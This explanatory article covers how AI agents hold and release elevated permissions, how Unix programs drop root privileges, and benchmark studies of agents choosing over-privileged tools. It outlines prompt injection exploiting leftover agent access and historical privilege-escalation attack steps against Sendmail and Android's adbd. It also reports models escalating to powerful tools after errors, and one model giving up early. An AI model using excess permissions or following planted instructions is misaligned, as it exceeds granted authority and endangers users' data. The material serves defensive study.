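# Releasing elevated permissions after a subtask: what AI agents do, and how to verify it

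## What it means for an agent to raise and release a permission

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, such as by reading files, running commands, querying databases or sending messages. An agent can usually do most of its job with modest permissions, but a particular step may require a stronger one, called an elevated permission. Once that step is over, either the agent must release the permission or something else must end it. If neither happens, the agent has residual authority, which is a permission that still works after the subtask that justified it has ended.

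Suppose an agent spends 60 minutes updating a company's web application. The new version stores a delivery note with each order, so the agent spends the first 4 minutes adding a column to the orders table in the production database, the live one that holds customers' data. Changing a table's structure like this is called a schema change, and it requires write access to the production database. The agent spends the other 56 minutes editing the application's documentation, which requires access only to the project's own files.

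### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text, so an agent pairs it with a second program, the runtime, which can open files and log in to databases. Makers of coding agents often call this program the harness. According to Anthropic's glossary for its coding agent Claude Code, the harness provides, among other things, file access, shell command execution, permission checks and the loop that chains actions together.

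Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, goes through that loop for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The runtime sends the model a prompt. It contains the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes.
2. The model returns either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a particular command.
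3. If the model has requested a tool call, the runtime carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.
4. The loop ends when the model requests no more tools and writes its message to the user.

A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and each call passes through the three layers of software described in UT Austin's course slides, *Coding agent fundamentals*. The model chooses the next step, but nothing on disk changes until the runtime runs the tool. The runtime checks the step against policy and routes it to a tool, and the operating system or an outside service executes it with ordinary permissions.

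The permission therefore belongs to the software around the model. When the agent adds its column to the orders table, the model writes the command, the runtime passes it to a database client, and the database checks the client's account name and password or token. The check doesn't depend on the model's reasons for the command. If the model then writes that it won't use the database again, the account still keeps the same permissions.

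### Least privilege and time

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They use "permission" to mean a particular form of access, such as reading or writing. An agent that only needs to look at the orders table should therefore have only permission to read that table.

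The principle leaves unclear how long "the job" lasts. If it lasts the whole hour, an agent with write access for 60 minutes arguably satisfies the principle, since the job did require write access. Matt Bishop's textbook chapter *Design Principles* (2002) removes the ambiguity by adding the rule that a program that needs extra rights for a specific action should give them up immediately when the action is complete. Bishop's example is a mail server that copies incoming messages into a holding directory, from which another program delivers them. The server needs the right to alter each file while writing it, but should give up that right as soon as it finishes, because it has no reason to open the file again. Bishop also concedes that most systems cannot divide permissions finely enough to apply the principle exactly.

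By that rule, the agent's write access is minimal at minute 2 and excessive at minute 5, although the grant (the record that gives the agent the permission) hasn't changed. An agent that keeps the access for the full hour holds it 15 times as long as the work required. Santos-Grueiro (2026) calls this leftover access "lingering authority", which is also the title of his paper.

Whether an agent still holds a permission is a separate question from what it remembers, but the two are easily confused because people call long-running agents "persistent" for several unrelated reasons. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) separates authority persistence, which means keeping credentials or permission to act after the original interaction, from the ability to resume a paused task and from the storage of past observations. The agent in the example can remember every column of the orders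 table and resume the documentation tomorrow without any right to write to the database. The worry is that an agent can hold a permission long after the consent behind it has lapsed, as *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out, and commonly no mechanism detects this.

Least privilege also depends on which plan the agent chooses. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, argue that trimming the permissions of a fixed plan solves only part of the problem, because a different plan might do the job just as well with fewer permissions. They propose that the agent first look for an adequate plan that needs only permissions already available under a valid grant, and ask for more only if it finds none. In the example, the agent could write the schema change as a script and leave the company's deployment system to run it. The agent would then never hold write access to production,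 so it would have nothing to release. However, it would have to wait for the deployment system, and some changes need adjusting while they run, so agents will still need elevated permissions for some steps.

### Who ends the permission

A permission can end by release, by revocation or by expiry, and the difference lies in who acts.

Release is the holder's own act of giving up the permission. For an agent, the model must make a tool call, and the runtime then closes the database connection and discards the token.

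The system or a person revokes a permission by removing it, regardless of what the holder does. Saltzer and Schroeder define revoking as taking away previously authorized access from a principal, their term for any entity that can receive authorizations. A database administrator can revoke an agent's access by disabling its account, and a runtime can do so by canceling the agent's token when the schema change passes its test.

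A permission can expire without anyone acting to remove it. Whoever grants it sets an end time in advance, and the system that checks the permission compares that time with the clock. Companies already do this for their staff. *Zero Trust, Least Privilege, and Just-in-Time Access*, a 2025 article, gives the example of a developer who receives elevated privileges on a production server for one task and a set duration.

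If the database refuses a write at minute 5, the agent may have released the permission, the runtime may have taken it away, or it may have expired. The refusal looks the same in each case, but only a release is evidence about how the model behaves. Even if a model has released its permissions in a hundred jobs, the permission stays active in a job where it omits the call, unless something else ends it. Expiry depends on someone guessing beforehand how long the work will take. A 15-minute limit on a 4-minute change leaves 11 minutes of residual authority, while a 3-minute limit may run out before the agent has finished.

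### The places where one permission lives

A running agent's write access to the production database can exist in five places at once, and removing it from one may leave it in the others.

The most basic case is the operating-system process, which is a running program. A process has the rights of the account that started it (on Unix, a numbered user ID) and keeps any files and connections it has already opened. Bishop explains that when a Unix process opens a file, the operating system checks its permission once and issues a file descriptor, which the process then uses to access the file. If the owner later withdraws permission to read the file, the process can still read it through that descriptor because the system does not repeat the check.

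Databases can behave in the same way. AWS's *Connecting to your DB instance using IAM authentication* describes login tokens for Amazon's hosted databases that expire after 15 minutes. But the token is used only for logging in, and AWS notes that it has no effect on an existing session. So if the agent connects at minute 1 and never closes the connection, the connection may still accept writes at minute 20, after the token has expired.

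Zhou and Zhang define an approval as an explicit confirmation, from a user or a designated reviewer, that permits a sensitive operation or widens the agent's grant. Coding agents can store these confirmations, so that a user who has approved one database command is not asked again for the next. The runtime then holds the stored approval as a rule about future commands, which can outlast the connection, the token and the subtask.

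A credential is a password, key or token that proves a right of access. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a capability as an unforgeable ticket, which anyone checking it can accept as proof that its presenter has access. Many modern tokens work this way, which makes them easy to copy. The agent's database token may be in a configuration file, in the settings that the runtime passes to each new process, and, if a command printed it, in the conversation, so deleting one copy leaves the others in place.

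The list of tools in the prompt is the part of the permission that the model can see. An agent that loses its database tool but keeps a general shell tool can still start a database client from the command line and log in with any credentials it finds. Zhou and Zhang distinguish the availability of a tool, which shows what an agent can invoke, from authorization, which governs what it may do. A restriction on one tool also may not cover others. Bolin writes that the sandbox Codex applies to its own shell tool does not extend to tools from outside servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

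Leaving the tool list unchanged can also save money. The model's provider can reuse earlier computation only while the beginning of the prompt stays identical, and the tool definitions are near the beginning. Removing the database tool at minute 5 may therefore mean paying to process the whole conversation again. When the sandbox settings change partway through a conversation, Codex appends a message describing the new permissions and leaves the earlier description in place.

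Finally, the agent may have shared the permission with helper agents, often called subagents, which coding agents can start to work on part of a job. Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, documents that background subagents inherit any tool permissions the user has already granted in the current session. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in subagents also inherit the parent conversation's permissions, with additional restrictions on tools. According to Docker's *Background agents*, the tools that a background helper runs inherit the parent session's permissions, and the parent has separate commands to list and stop these helpers. If a runtime copies the permissions when the helper starts, revoking them later in the parent will not revoke the helper's copy.

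Helpers are only the most visible case. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) call any object that can preserve, transmit or exercise authority a "carrier". They list child processes, delegated credentials, queue records, timers, scheduled jobs and retry records. Checking that the agent's process has exited doesn't show whether it scheduled a job to run later.

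### The database example at minute 5

The schema change finished at minute 4 and the agent has opened the documentation. For its write access to be gone in every place, all of the following must be true:

- No process that the agent started still has an open connection with write rights to the production database.
- The runtime holds no approval under which a write to that database would go ahead without a new question to the user.
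- The database refuses a login with the credential from the schema change, and with any credential that the agent derived from it.
- The next prompt contains no tool for writing to the production database, and the shell tool provides no way round.
- No helper agent, scheduled job or queued request can still write to the database.

The agent must also still be able to edit the documentation, because shutting down the whole session would satisfy every item on the list but prevent the agent from finishing the job.

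These conditions prevent different things. If the database rejects every connection and credential the agent can reach, a leftover approval cannot by itself change any data. The approval becomes dangerous when the runtime can issue a new credential on request, because the agent can then use the old approval to regain access without asking anyone. A leftover tool with no working credential only leads to failed calls.

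A permission can be gone even though the name of the orders table remains in the conversation. Santos-Grueiro regards the name as harmless, because authority over a resource is absent when no call to it through the runtime can succeed without a fresh grant. The database client may stay installed, the network may still reach the server, and company policy may allow another schema change next week. The test at minute 5 is whether a write would succeed then without a fresh grant. A working password left in the conversation is not harmless, because it is a credential wherever it appears.

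### Why the leftover matters with a well-behaved model

An agent that has moved on to documentation usually won't use its database access, but even a model that follows its instructions can use it by mistake. Suppose the documentation explains how to reset the test data, and the agent runs the commands to check the explanation. If its settings still point to the production database, the reset may delete real orders if the agent still has write access, but will fail with an error message if it doesn't.

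The agent also reads text by other people, some of which may contain instructions planted by an attacker (prompt injection). Santos-Grueiro assumes an attacker who can place such text in repository files, issue reports, retrieved documentation or tool output. This attacker can exploit a legitimate tool that has more permission than the task requires, without breaking into the runtime. A document can supply facts for the agent's work, but as Zhou and Zhang stress, entering the agent's context gives it no authority to permit anything. However, a permission left over from minute 4 already permits the action, so the attacker only needs the model to follow the planted instruction. The timing in the example adds to the risk, because the agent does most of its reading during the 56 minutes when it does not need write access.

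Someone who copies the database token from a log file or a configuration file can use it from another machine, however well the agent behaves. Ending the permission at minute 4 does not stop a thief who uses the token at minute 3, but it does make every copy useless from then on, provided that the database itself rejects the token and the agent has not merely deleted its own copy.

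## Dropping root privileges in a Unix program and checking the result

Long before AI agents existed, some programs had to give up permissions partway through a job. On Unix systems such as Linux, Solaris and FreeBSD, an account called root can access everything on the machine, and some programs need its power for only one step. A web server, for example, traditionally needs root to open its network port but not to answer requests. Giving up this power is called "dropping privileges". It is a release because the program makes the system call itself, and the operating system then enforces the result. Yet several widely used programs could still act as root after making the call, in some cases even though it had reported success.

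### The three user IDs

Root's user ID is the number 0. Every process carries three user IDs, which Chen, Wagner and Dean (2002), in *Setuid Demystified*, define as follows:

- The real user ID identifies the owner of the process, usually the person who started it.
- The effective user ID is the one that the kernel, the core of the operating system, uses for most access decisions.
- The saved user ID stores an earlier ID so that the process can return to it.

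A process has root privileges while its effective user ID is 0. To drop them temporarily, it sets its effective ID to an ordinary user's and keeps 0 in its saved ID so it can restore it later. To drop them permanently, it must remove the 0 from its real, effective and saved IDs. An ordinary process may set its effective ID to its real or saved ID, so it could become root again if either were still 0.

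Early Unix had only the real and effective IDs, and a process could not lower its effective ID from root and raise it again later. System V solved this by adding the saved ID, and BSD by letting a process swap its real and effective IDs. Modern systems combine parts of both designs and have four overlapping calls for changing the IDs. `seteuid` changes only the effective ID, and `setresuid` sets each of the three IDs directly. `setreuid` sets the real and effective IDs and sometimes changes the saved ID too. `setuid` changes either one ID or all three, depending on the system and the caller's privileges.

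These calls matter most in setuid programs, which are files marked to run with the rights of their owner, whoever starts them. If user 1000 starts a setuid program owned by root, the process begins with a real user ID of 1000 and effective and saved user IDs of 0.

*The murky issue of changing process identity* (Tsafrir, da Silva and Wagner, 2008) gives the example of a Mahjongg game with a shared high-score file. Players must not be able to edit the file directly, so the game switches to the file owner's identity to record a score, then switches back to the player's. Programmers call it privilege bracketing when a program raises its privilege just before the step that needs it and lowers it just afterwards.

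Bracketing limits the damage from programming mistakes. If the game deletes the wrong file between score updates, it has only the player's rights. But an attacker who takes over the process can raise the privilege again with the same call the game uses. Tsafrir and colleagues therefore want setuid programs to keep the raised periods few and short, and to give up the ability to raise privilege as soon as no later step needs it. A program that needs root until the end can instead split into two processes, only one of which holds root. An AI agent has the same weakness as the game if its runtime can fetch a new database credential under an old approval.

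### A server that opens a protected port

Suppose a web server should run under an ordinary account with ID 1001 but needs port 443. Unix traditionally lets only root open ports below 1024, so the machine starts the server as root, with all three IDs at 0, and the server drops to account 1001 after opening the port. The table gives the real, effective and saved IDs, in that order, for a correct drop and for one that leaves the saved ID at 0.

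| Step | Correct drop | Faulty drop |
|---|---|---|
| The server starts as root | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| It opens port 443 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| It drops to account 1001 | 1001, 1001, 1001 | 1001, 1001, 0 |
| It asks for root again | 1001, 1001, 1001 (the kernel refuses) | 1001, 0, 0 (the kernel agrees) |

The correct server calls `setresuid(1001, 1001, 1001)`. The faulty one calls `setresuid(1001, 1001, -1)`, where -1 leaves the saved ID unchanged. Until the last step, both servers have the same access to files, and an administrator who checks their effective IDs sees 1001 for each. Ordinary use of the website wouldn't reveal the fault either. It shows only if code in the process tries to regain root, and the first code to try may be an attacker's.

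The server must also specify which account to switch to. Many setuid programs drop privileges with `setuid(getuid())`, which sets the ID to that of the person who started the program. A server started at boot has a real ID of 0, so the same line would leave it running as root. The manual page *SETUID(7)* advises servers that handle traffic for other people to avoid this line, because the ID of whoever started them is almost certainly the wrong one.

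### Groups first, then the user ID

A process also has a real, an effective and a saved group ID, and a list of further groups called supplementary groups. Unix lets the owner of a file open it to a group, so a server that has changed its user IDs but still belongs to root's groups may be able to read files that account 1001 can't. The server should therefore drop its privileges in this order:

1. Replace the supplementary groups with those of account 1001.
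2. Set all three group IDs.
3. Set all three user IDs.

The kernel lets a process choose its groups freely only while its effective *user* ID is 0. A group ID of 0 does not give it this power. If the server changes its user IDs first, the kernel will refuse its requests to change groups, and the server will keep root's groups.

A setuid program that drops its user IDs before its group IDs can keep access to root's group without getting an error. Chen and colleagues trace a program started by user 100 in group 200 that runs with root's user and group IDs. It drops the user IDs correctly and then calls `setgid(getgid())`. Because the program is no longer root, this call changes only the effective group ID and leaves the saved one at 0. The call succeeds, but an attacker can later use the saved ID to regain root's group.

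A program that has dropped its privileges temporarily must restore them in the reverse of the order in which it dropped them. SerenityOS's *Overview of real, effective, and saved user and group IDs* says that programs on that system must restore the user first, then the group. The process needs root's user ID before it can change its groups again.

Leaving a group can increase what a process may do. *Minimizing privilege for building HPC containers* (2021) points out that Unix checks a file's permissions for its owner, then for its group, then for everyone else, and applies the first that matches. Suppose a file is closed to the group "contractors" but readable by everyone else. A process in that group can't read the file, but can after leaving the group. The server should therefore take on exactly the groups that account 1001 belongs to, rather than as few as possible.

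### What the kernels did in 2002

Chen and colleagues investigated what each call actually did, because the manual pages were often incomplete or wrong. They compared the kernels of Linux 2.4.18, Solaris 8 and FreeBSD 4.4, at first by reading the source code. That was slow and error-prone, so they used a program to build a model of each kernel.

They treated the kernel as a finite-state machine, a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them. Each state is one combination of the three user IDs, and each call moves the process from one state to another. With 32-bit IDs there are 2^96 combinations, far too many to try. But the kernels treat all ordinary accounts alike, because they only test whether two IDs are equal or whether one is 0, copy one ID to another, or set an ID to 0. A process with the IDs 100, 100, 100 therefore behaves like one with 200, 200, 200. If a program uses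 only root and one ordinary account, each of the three IDs has two possible values, which leaves eight states.

The program that built the model ran as root. For every state and every possible call, it started a child process, put the child into that state, made the call and recorded the resulting IDs. This took a few seconds. The authors still had to read the source code to confirm that the kernels treat all ordinary accounts the same way, but they no longer had to work out each call's effect by hand. The method depends on nothing else changing the IDs during a call, which may not be true in a program with several threads (parts that run at the same time and share memory). The authors also combined the model with a model of a program to find the lines that might run with privilege.

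The most dangerous difference between Unix systems was in `setuid`. On Linux and Solaris, a successful call sets all three user IDs (real, effective and saved) if the effective ID is 0, and otherwise sets only the effective ID. On FreeBSD, it always sets all three. POSIX, the standard meant to make Unix systems compatible, allowed both behaviors because it let each system's developers decide which processes had "appropriate privileges".

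A setuid-root program started by user 1000 has real, effective and saved user IDs of 1000, 0, 0. Dropping root temporarily with `seteuid(1000)` changes them to 1000, 1000, 0. If the program then calls `setuid(1000)` to make the drop permanent, FreeBSD changes the IDs to 1000, 1000, 1000. On Linux and Solaris, the call succeeds but leaves them at 1000, 1000, 0, because the effective ID already has the requested value. If the program belongs to an ordinary account instead of root, `setuid` leaves the saved ID unchanged on Linux and Solaris even without an earlier temporary drop, because the effective ID was never 0.

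The model also exposed mistakes in the documentation. FreeBSD's manual page said an ordinary process could swap its real and effective IDs, but the swap fails when the real, effective and saved IDs are 100, 200 and 100. Red Hat's manual page for `setgid` said the call checks the effective group ID, but it checks the effective user ID.

*Setuid Demystified* reports a bug in the Linux kernel. Besides the real, effective and saved user IDs, Linux has a fourth, the `fsuid`, which controls access to files and normally follows the effective ID. The kernel was supposed to ensure that the `fsuid` could be 0 only if at least one of the other three was 0, so that a program written for other systems could drop root without handling the `fsuid`. A sequence of three calls broke this rule by leaving the `fsuid` at 0 while the other three IDs were nonzero, so the process could still open files as root.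 Linux developers confirmed the bug.

Chen and colleagues advise programmers to avoid `setuid` entirely and use `setresuid` wherever it exists, because it sets each ID explicitly and makes either all the requested changes or none. They wrote three functions, which drop privilege temporarily, drop it permanently and restore it. They tested these in OpenSSH 2.5.2, a program for logging in to other machines. Its 15 calls that changed user IDs served eight tasks: four permanent drops, two temporary drops and two restorations. The new functions could do all eight, but they did not handle groups.

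### What the later papers corrected

Tsafrir and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the 2002 paper, filled that gap six years later. Their function takes a target account, sets the supplementary groups, group IDs and user IDs in that order, then reads them all back and compares them with the target. They recommend that the program stop at once if a step fails or a value differs. A program that only returns an error may continue with only some of its IDs changed.

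To see how common faults in dropping privileges still were, the researchers looked for a new one and found it in the first program they examined, the widely used mail server Exim. Exim relied on `setuid` to change all three user IDs even when it was not running as root, but in that case the call changed only the effective ID on Linux, Solaris and AIX. Reading the IDs back would have exposed the mistake. An attacker who took over Exim could recover its special privileges and, for example, read all the mail on the system.

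However, a program can't reliably read back all of its user and group IDs. POSIX provides no call for reading the saved IDs, so the function uses whatever each system offers. POSIX also lets a system either include or omit the effective group ID in the list of supplementary groups. If that ID is in the list, the program can't tell whether it is also a supplementary group. The function accepts the list in that case, which its authors concede is not completely safe.

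Their tests also showed why a program should set the supplementary groups before the group ID. FreeBSD stored the effective group ID as the first entry in the list of supplementary groups, so replacing the list also changed the effective group ID. On AIX, a process not running as root could change only its effective IDs, so it couldn't permanently drop another account's privileges. The researchers tested their code on four systems, but still suggested that developers might wait for others to review it before relying on it. The code doesn't cover programs with several active threads.

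Both papers put much of the blame on the design of the calls. Dittmer and Tripunitara (2014), in *The UNIX Process Identity Crisis*, defend part of that design. They rewrote the POSIX descriptions of the three standardized calls in a precise notation and found two of them unambiguous and logically consistent. According to Dittmer's thesis of the same name, this result depends on some reasonable assumptions. The standard's flaws could also be fixed, but that might break programs that rely on the present behaviour. They also repeated the enumeration of states, reported problems in the earlier replacement functions, and wrote new ones with stronger guarantees against partial changes.

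Programmers have to work around the problem whether the standard or the kernels are at fault. *SETUID(2)* in the Linux Programmer's Manual describes a call that sets the real and saved IDs only for a privileged process, so a program that has temporarily given up root can make the call and still have root as its saved ID. The portable function in O'Reilly's *Dropping Privileges in setuid Programs* needs separate code for the BSD systems and for Linux and Solaris.

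### Sendmail and the Linux capabilities bug

The mail server Sendmail was once a setuid program owned by root, because ordinary users needed it to put their messages in a protected queue. Before doing anything risky on a user's behalf, it called `setuid(getuid())` to drop root permanently. Its effective ID was 0 at that point, so the call should have set all three IDs to the user's. *Sendmail Workaround for Linux Capabilities Bug* (Sendmail, 2000), a security advisory from June 2000, warned that an attacker could prevent this on Linux.

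Linux divides root's power into parts that its developers call capabilities. (They have nothing to do with the unforgeable tickets that Saltzer and Schroeder call by that name.) One of them, `CAP_SETUID`, is the right to set any user ID, and `setuid` changes all three IDs only if the process has it. Root's processes normally do. But in kernels up to version 2.2.15, ordinary users could withhold capabilities from the programs they started, including programs that ran as root. The attack by a user with the ID 1000 went like this:

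1. The attacker gives up the right to pass on `CAP_SETUID` and then starts Sendmail. The process has the IDs 1000, 0, 0 but lacks the capability.
2. Sendmail calls `setuid(1000)`. The kernel treats it as an unprivileged process and changes only the effective ID, giving 1000, 1000, 0.
3. The call reports success, and Sendmail carries on as if it had dropped root permanently.
4. The attacker takes over the process, for example through a buffer overrun (input too long for the memory set aside for it), and sets the effective ID back to 0.

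Linux Today's *Serious Linux Kernel Bug Discovered* quotes Alan Cox, a leading Linux developer, who warned that the kernel bug affected even programs that checked the return value of `setuid`. Sendmail 8.10.2 therefore called `setuid(0)` after dropping root privileges to test whether it could regain them. If the call succeeded, Sendmail refused to continue, unless root itself had started the process and it was therefore entitled to those privileges.

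Sendmail had been unable to give up root because a user could withhold the capability it needed to do so. The proper fix was in the kernel. Version 2.2.16 stopped ordinary users from withholding capabilities in this way, but this also removed a feature that some developers wanted. When one of them complained, Theodore Ts'o (2000), in *Re: Process Capabilities on 2.2.16*, replied that the change was deliberate, because an attacker must not be able to deny privileges to setuid programs at will.

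Sendmail's developers later ran into a similar problem when they reduced the program's privileges themselves. Chen and colleagues recount that from version 8.12.0, Sendmail no longer ran as root and instead belonged to a group called `smmsp`, which could write to the mail queue. It dropped the group with `setgid(getgid())`, following its old method for user IDs. Without root's user ID, the call changed only the effective group ID, so an attacker could recover the group from the saved group ID. The new version was still safer overall.

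### Android's debugging service

Android developers use `adb` to run commands on a phone from a computer. According to Android's *How does ADB root/unroot work?*, the phone's `adbd` service always starts as root, then checks whether to switch to a less powerful account called `shell`. On phones sold to consumers, it should always switch.

In Android 1.6 to 2.2, `adbd` called `setuid` to switch from root to the `shell` account but did not check whether the call had worked. The vulnerability database entry *RageAgainstTheCage adb* explains how an attacker could make it fail. Linux limits how many processes an account may run, and before version 3.1, `setuid` could return an error if the new account had reached its limit. An attacker with access to `shell` could start processes under that account until it reached the limit. The next time `adbd` started, its `setuid` call would fail and it would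 continue as root. The entry marks this explanation as lacking a citation, but it fits the way Linux worked at the time.

Sebastian Krahmer found the flaw in `adbd` on 21 August 2010, and Android's developers fixed it six days later. The call's return value correctly indicated failure, but the program ignored it, whereas Sendmail's call had returned success for an incomplete drop. OmniROM's copy of the fix, *Fix bug 2950316. Check return values*, makes `adbd` exit if it can't complete a step that prepares for dropping root privileges.

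Android's developers repeatedly addressed the problem of unchecked return values. In *When dropping privileges, check return values*, Kralevich added the missing checks to another program. The change also added a missing `setgid` call, because the program had been keeping root's group. In *Check the return value of setuid(2)*, Lucangeli Obes (2017) wanted the compiler to warn about any code that ignored the result, so that programmers would not have to remember to check it.

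A year later, *adb: Correctly drop caps when ambient capabilities are used* (Chavez, 2018) changed how `adbd` gives up capabilities. Chavez tested the change by reading the running process's capabilities from the kernel. Four of the five capability sets were empty. The fifth, which limits the capabilities that programs started later can gain, still had two entries, a detail that a return value would not have shown.

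### The check in OpenSSH

OpenSSH adopted a check that would catch both kinds of failure. A 2005 slide from OpenBSD, the project that develops it, credits the recommendations in *Setuid Demystified* and outlines the procedure:

1. Use `setresuid` where the system has it, and otherwise `seteuid` followed by `setuid`.
2. Try to restore the old user ID, and stop the program if that succeeds.
3. Read the effective and real IDs, and stop the program if they show that it has not dropped the privilege.

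The program tries to restore the old ID mainly to check the saved ID, which it can't read in a standard way. In the faulty server above, the real and effective IDs are both 1001, so reading them back would not reveal the problem, but an attempt to become root would succeed and show that the saved ID is 0. Reading the IDs is still necessary because a server that had switched to the wrong ordinary account would also fail to become root.

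If the attempt to regain root succeeds, the process is root again and must stop rather than log a warning and continue. Stopping makes the service unavailable, but continuing would mean handling strangers' requests with root privileges. The attempt must also target the specific privilege the program gave up. If the program had been running as an ordinary account called Alice, it must try to recover Alice's user ID, because failing to become root would not show that it had lost Alice's privileges. The program must test separately whether it can regain the group privileges it gave up.

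These lessons now appear in general guidance for programmers. CWE is a public catalogue of software weaknesses, and the CERT C Coding Standard is a set of rules for writing secure programs in C. Two entries in each deal directly with dropping privileges.

| Entry | Weakness or rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-271 | A program passes control of a resource to someone without first dropping privileges that this person lacks | A server runs a user's command while it is still root |
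| CWE-273 | A program tries to drop privileges but does not check, or wrongly checks, whether it succeeded | Android's `adbd` ignored the error from `setuid` |
| POS36-C | Drop privileges in the correct order | A program changes its user IDs before its groups |
| POS37-C | Make sure that the drop succeeded | Sendmail, before it tried to become root again |

The title of POS36-C calls this order a "revocation order", although the program is giving up its own privileges.

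Windows programs face a similar problem with impersonation. As *Windows And Linux Operating Systems From A Security Perspective* (2012) describes, a Windows server can replace its access token, the object that records its rights, with a client's. Windows then uses the client's rights to decide whether the server can open a file. The server ends the impersonation by calling `RevertToSelf`.

Usually the client has fewer rights than the server, so ending the impersonation with `RevertToSelf` raises the server's privileges. An attacker's code inside the server can make the same call, just as it can copy a 0 back from the saved ID on Unix. But if an administrator connects to a server that has limited rights, the server gains privileges by impersonating the administrator and must give them up afterwards. If `RevertToSelf` fails and the server ignores the error, it may handle the next person's request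 with the administrator's rights, so it should stop instead, as OpenSSH does.

### What survives a correct drop

Even if all the IDs are right, the process may keep access it obtained earlier. It keeps its read and write access to files that are already open after a drop, according to the FreeBSD-style manual page at man.bsd.lv. The web server depends on a similar rule to keep using port 443 after giving up the right to open it. But the server also keeps access to any private key or password file that it opened as root and did not close.

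Each new process begins with a copy of its parent's IDs, so a helper that the server starts before dropping root remains root even if the server later changes its own IDs. To start another program, Unix uses `fork` to create a child process and then `exec` to load the program into it. *SETUID(7)* says it is vital to drop privileges between these two steps for programs that run at a user's request, and warns against letting such programs inherit open files.

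A process that has permanently dropped root can still start a setuid program owned by root. The kernel then gives that program root's effective and saved user IDs, as it does for anyone allowed to run the file. On Linux, a process can set the `no_new_privs` flag, which prevents it and its descendants from gaining privileges this way.

A thread can also keep root after the program drops it. Linux keeps separate user IDs for each thread, so the standard C library has to change them one by one when a program calls `setuid`. EWONTFIX describes a server that opens a protected port, drops root and then runs code supplied by a user. At the time, glibc, the usual C library on Linux, skipped any thread that was about to exit, so the user's code could briefly share memory with a thread that was still root. The main thread would pass every check in OpenSSH's procedure, because each check covers only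 the thread that runs it.

In the last example, the remaining permission lies outside the process. `sudo` is a command that lets an authorized user run another command as root, usually after typing a password. It records that the user has done so, and by default, further `sudo` commands from the same terminal need no password for the next five minutes. During that time, anyone who can type into that terminal can run another command as root, even if the original command has finished and no process is still running as root. An ID check would not detect this.

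If a user types a password so that a coding agent sharing the terminal can install one package, the agent can also run any other `sudo` command there until the five-minute timeout expires. The user can end this early with `sudo -k`, which makes `sudo` ask for the password again.

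## Judging whether a model limits its own use of permissions

A Unix program drops root because a programmer wrote the call into it, and anyone can read the code to see when. In an AI agent, the model chooses each step during the run, so it releases a permission only if it outputs a release request at the right moment. Measuring how often a model does this requires observing many runs.

In the database example from earlier, an agent that needs to add a column to the orders table could show restraint in several ways:

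- It picks a tool that can only change that table over an administrator's account that can change everything.
- It uses its write access for the column and leaves the customers table alone.
- It gives up the access when the schema change passes its test at minute 4.
- It checks that a write would now fail.

An agent can do some of these and not others. If it picks the narrowest tool, adds only the column and keeps its access until minute 60, it has chosen its tool well and stayed within its scope but has not released the permission. If it edits the customers table and then gives up its access, it has released the permission despite exceeding its scope. Researchers have measured tool choice in detail and have some evidence on scope and checking, but they seem not to have measured release.

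### Choosing the weaker of two sufficient tools

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks. Each task gives the agent three standard tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can do the job. Two language models and then human reviewers checked this, so an agent that picks a powerful tool can't have needed it. In one task, the agent has to change an employee's manager. The standard tools go through the personnel department's normal workflow, while the powerful ones write straight to the employee database, skip the department's processing or use master credentials to update every company directory.

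The agent has five turns, and standard tools can fail at first with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The main measure is the share of tasks in which the agent calls a powerful tool before it has tried all the standard ones. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did it in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

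Agents mostly choose powerful tools in reaction to errors. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in 5 tasks, switched to one after trying a single standard tool in 13, and switched after trying two standard tools in 35. Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce this behaviour. The rate fell from 68.8% to 62.5% for one small model but rose from 50.4% to 60.7% for another.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran all 544 tasks on eight models. They labeled each tool with its privilege class and a cost from 1 to 10, and in some runs also told the agent to prefer the least privilege and retry failed tools. They did not enforce the labels or the instructions, so the agent could ignore them.

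They also noticed that the benchmark's measure doesn't count a call to a powerful tool if the agent has first tried each of the three standard tools once, even though in their version a second call to any standard tool would have worked. In one task, where Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article without labels, it tried one standard tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three standard tools before using the same powerful one, which the benchmark counts as an improvement. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first standard tool and succeeded.

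The table therefore shows, for six of the models, how often the agent used a powerful tool too early and how often it finished the task without one. All figures are percentages of the 544 tasks.

| Model | Too early, no help | Too early, labels and instruction | Finished without one, no help | Finished without one, labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 16.2 | 6.4 | 12.7 |
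| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 2.9 | 18.8 | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 50.9 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 11.9 | 20.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never used a powerful tool too early, but without help it completed only 19.9% of the tasks by any means. It usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. That is safe, but a model that gives up early has fewer chances to misuse powerful tools, so its low rate is weak evidence of how it would behave on a task it finished. Newer models may also behave differently from those in either study.

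ToolPrivBench comes closest to testing release with 91 tasks where the powerful tools make a lasting change but a temporary one would be enough. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had their highest rates of choosing the powerful tools on these tasks, at 16.5% and 6.6%. But the agent chooses a tool before it does the work, and all six tools are for doing the task itself, not for releasing a permission afterward.

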